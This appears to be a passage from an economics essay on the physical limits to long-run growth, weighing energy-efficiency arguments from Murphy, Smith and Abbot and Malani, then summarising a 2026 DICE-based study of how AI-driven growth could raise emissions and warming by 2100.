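GDP measures value, and people can create more value from the same resources. Abbot and Malani imagine a country with a fixed amount of land, where people can still build taller houses or televise a play that once only a theatre audience could see. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, likewise objects that Murphy confuses economic growth with growth in energy use. He adds that economists' models of "long-run" growth describe decades, not the next 400 years.

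World output has grown faster than energy use, but energy use has still risen. Between 1965 and 2020, by Abbot and Malani's figures, world population grew by 1.54 percent a year, income per person by 1.73 percent, and energy use by 2.07 percent. Output per unit of energy therefore rose by about 1.2 percent a year and nearly doubled over the period, while total energy use tripled. Some countries appear to have done better because they import goods that take a lot of energy to make, but trade doesn't affect world totals.

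If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would rise by only 0.53 percent a year and take about 1,700 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth. Income growth of 1.2 percent a year would need no extra energy, because gains in energy efficiency would offset it. If output grew by 30 percent a year, however, the same efficiency gains would delay the point at which energy use matches that sunlight by only a year, from 35 years to 36. To hold energy use constant at that growth rate, people would have to cut the energy used per dollar of output by 23 percent every year.

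Murphy replies that efficiency has limits too. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) projects only about a twofold gain across the economy, which would take 58 years at 1.2 percent a year. Output per unit of energy can rise further if people spend more on things that need little energy, such as counselling or art, but those activities would have to make up almost the whole economy. If half the economy depends on physical resources and stops growing while total output keeps growing at 2.3 percent a year, that half's share falls to 5 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after two.

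Food and energy would then cost people almost nothing. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Smith answers that air is essential, limited and free, and nobody has bought it all up. But air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants, while energy at its physical limit would be scarce.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else. If it is below one, slow growth in physical goods holds back the whole economy, but if it is above one, the rest of the economy can keep growing faster than physical goods do. Economists can't measure this elasticity for an economy hundreds of times richer than ours. In Abbot and Malani's growth model, waste heat either never limits growth or limits it within a few hundred years, depending on which plausible parameter values they choose.

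In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky makes the very favourable assumptions that the best second of a person's life is worth a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Even then, growth of 2 percent a year would reach the resulting total value in about 9,000 years. (His figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) He concedes that this doesn't prove longer growth impossible, but sees no good reason to expect it.

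### Climate limits within this century

At present growth rates, waste heat would not become a problem until the 23rd century or later, but carbon dioxide is already a problem, and faster growth could make it worse within decades.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. In the August 2026 version, AI speeds up technical progress and increases capital's role in production. Data centres emit more carbon per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy, but using AI cuts emissions elsewhere and helps people adapt to a warmer climate.

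In the first of two scenarios, AI resembles earlier information technology. In the second, it resembles an industrial revolution. The results below assume that governments do little about emissions, and that the average carbon price rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to about $43 by 2100.

| In 2100 | DICE without AI | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP per person | 1.8 percent | 2.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
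| Emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming from AI | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |

AI leaves people better off in both scenarios, but a carbon tax at the best level would preserve far more of the gain, reducing the loss to 3.6 percent of AI's benefits in the slower scenario and 1.1 percent in the faster one. Climate policy also makes investment in AI more attractive, since a less damaged economy earns more from it. In the faster scenario, the best rate of AI investment in 2100 is 5.1 percent of output under weak climate policy and 12.7 percent if governments hold warming below 2°C.

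Ye and colleagues found little direct evidence for the faster scenario, so they matched its growth to past industrial revolutions. Even then, growth stays far below 10 percent. They also assume that AI will cut emissions elsewhere by 3 billion tonnes in 2035 at no cost, and that it could eventually prevent up to 42 percent of climate damage.

The model's treatment of energy matters most. It has no separate energy sector, and it fixes in advance how fast the carbon emitted per dollar of data centres falls. In the faster scenario, computing alone emits 40 billion tonnes in 2100, about two thirds as much as the entire economy does in DICE without AI. Companies could avoid much of that by running their data centres on clean electricity, without giving up any growth.
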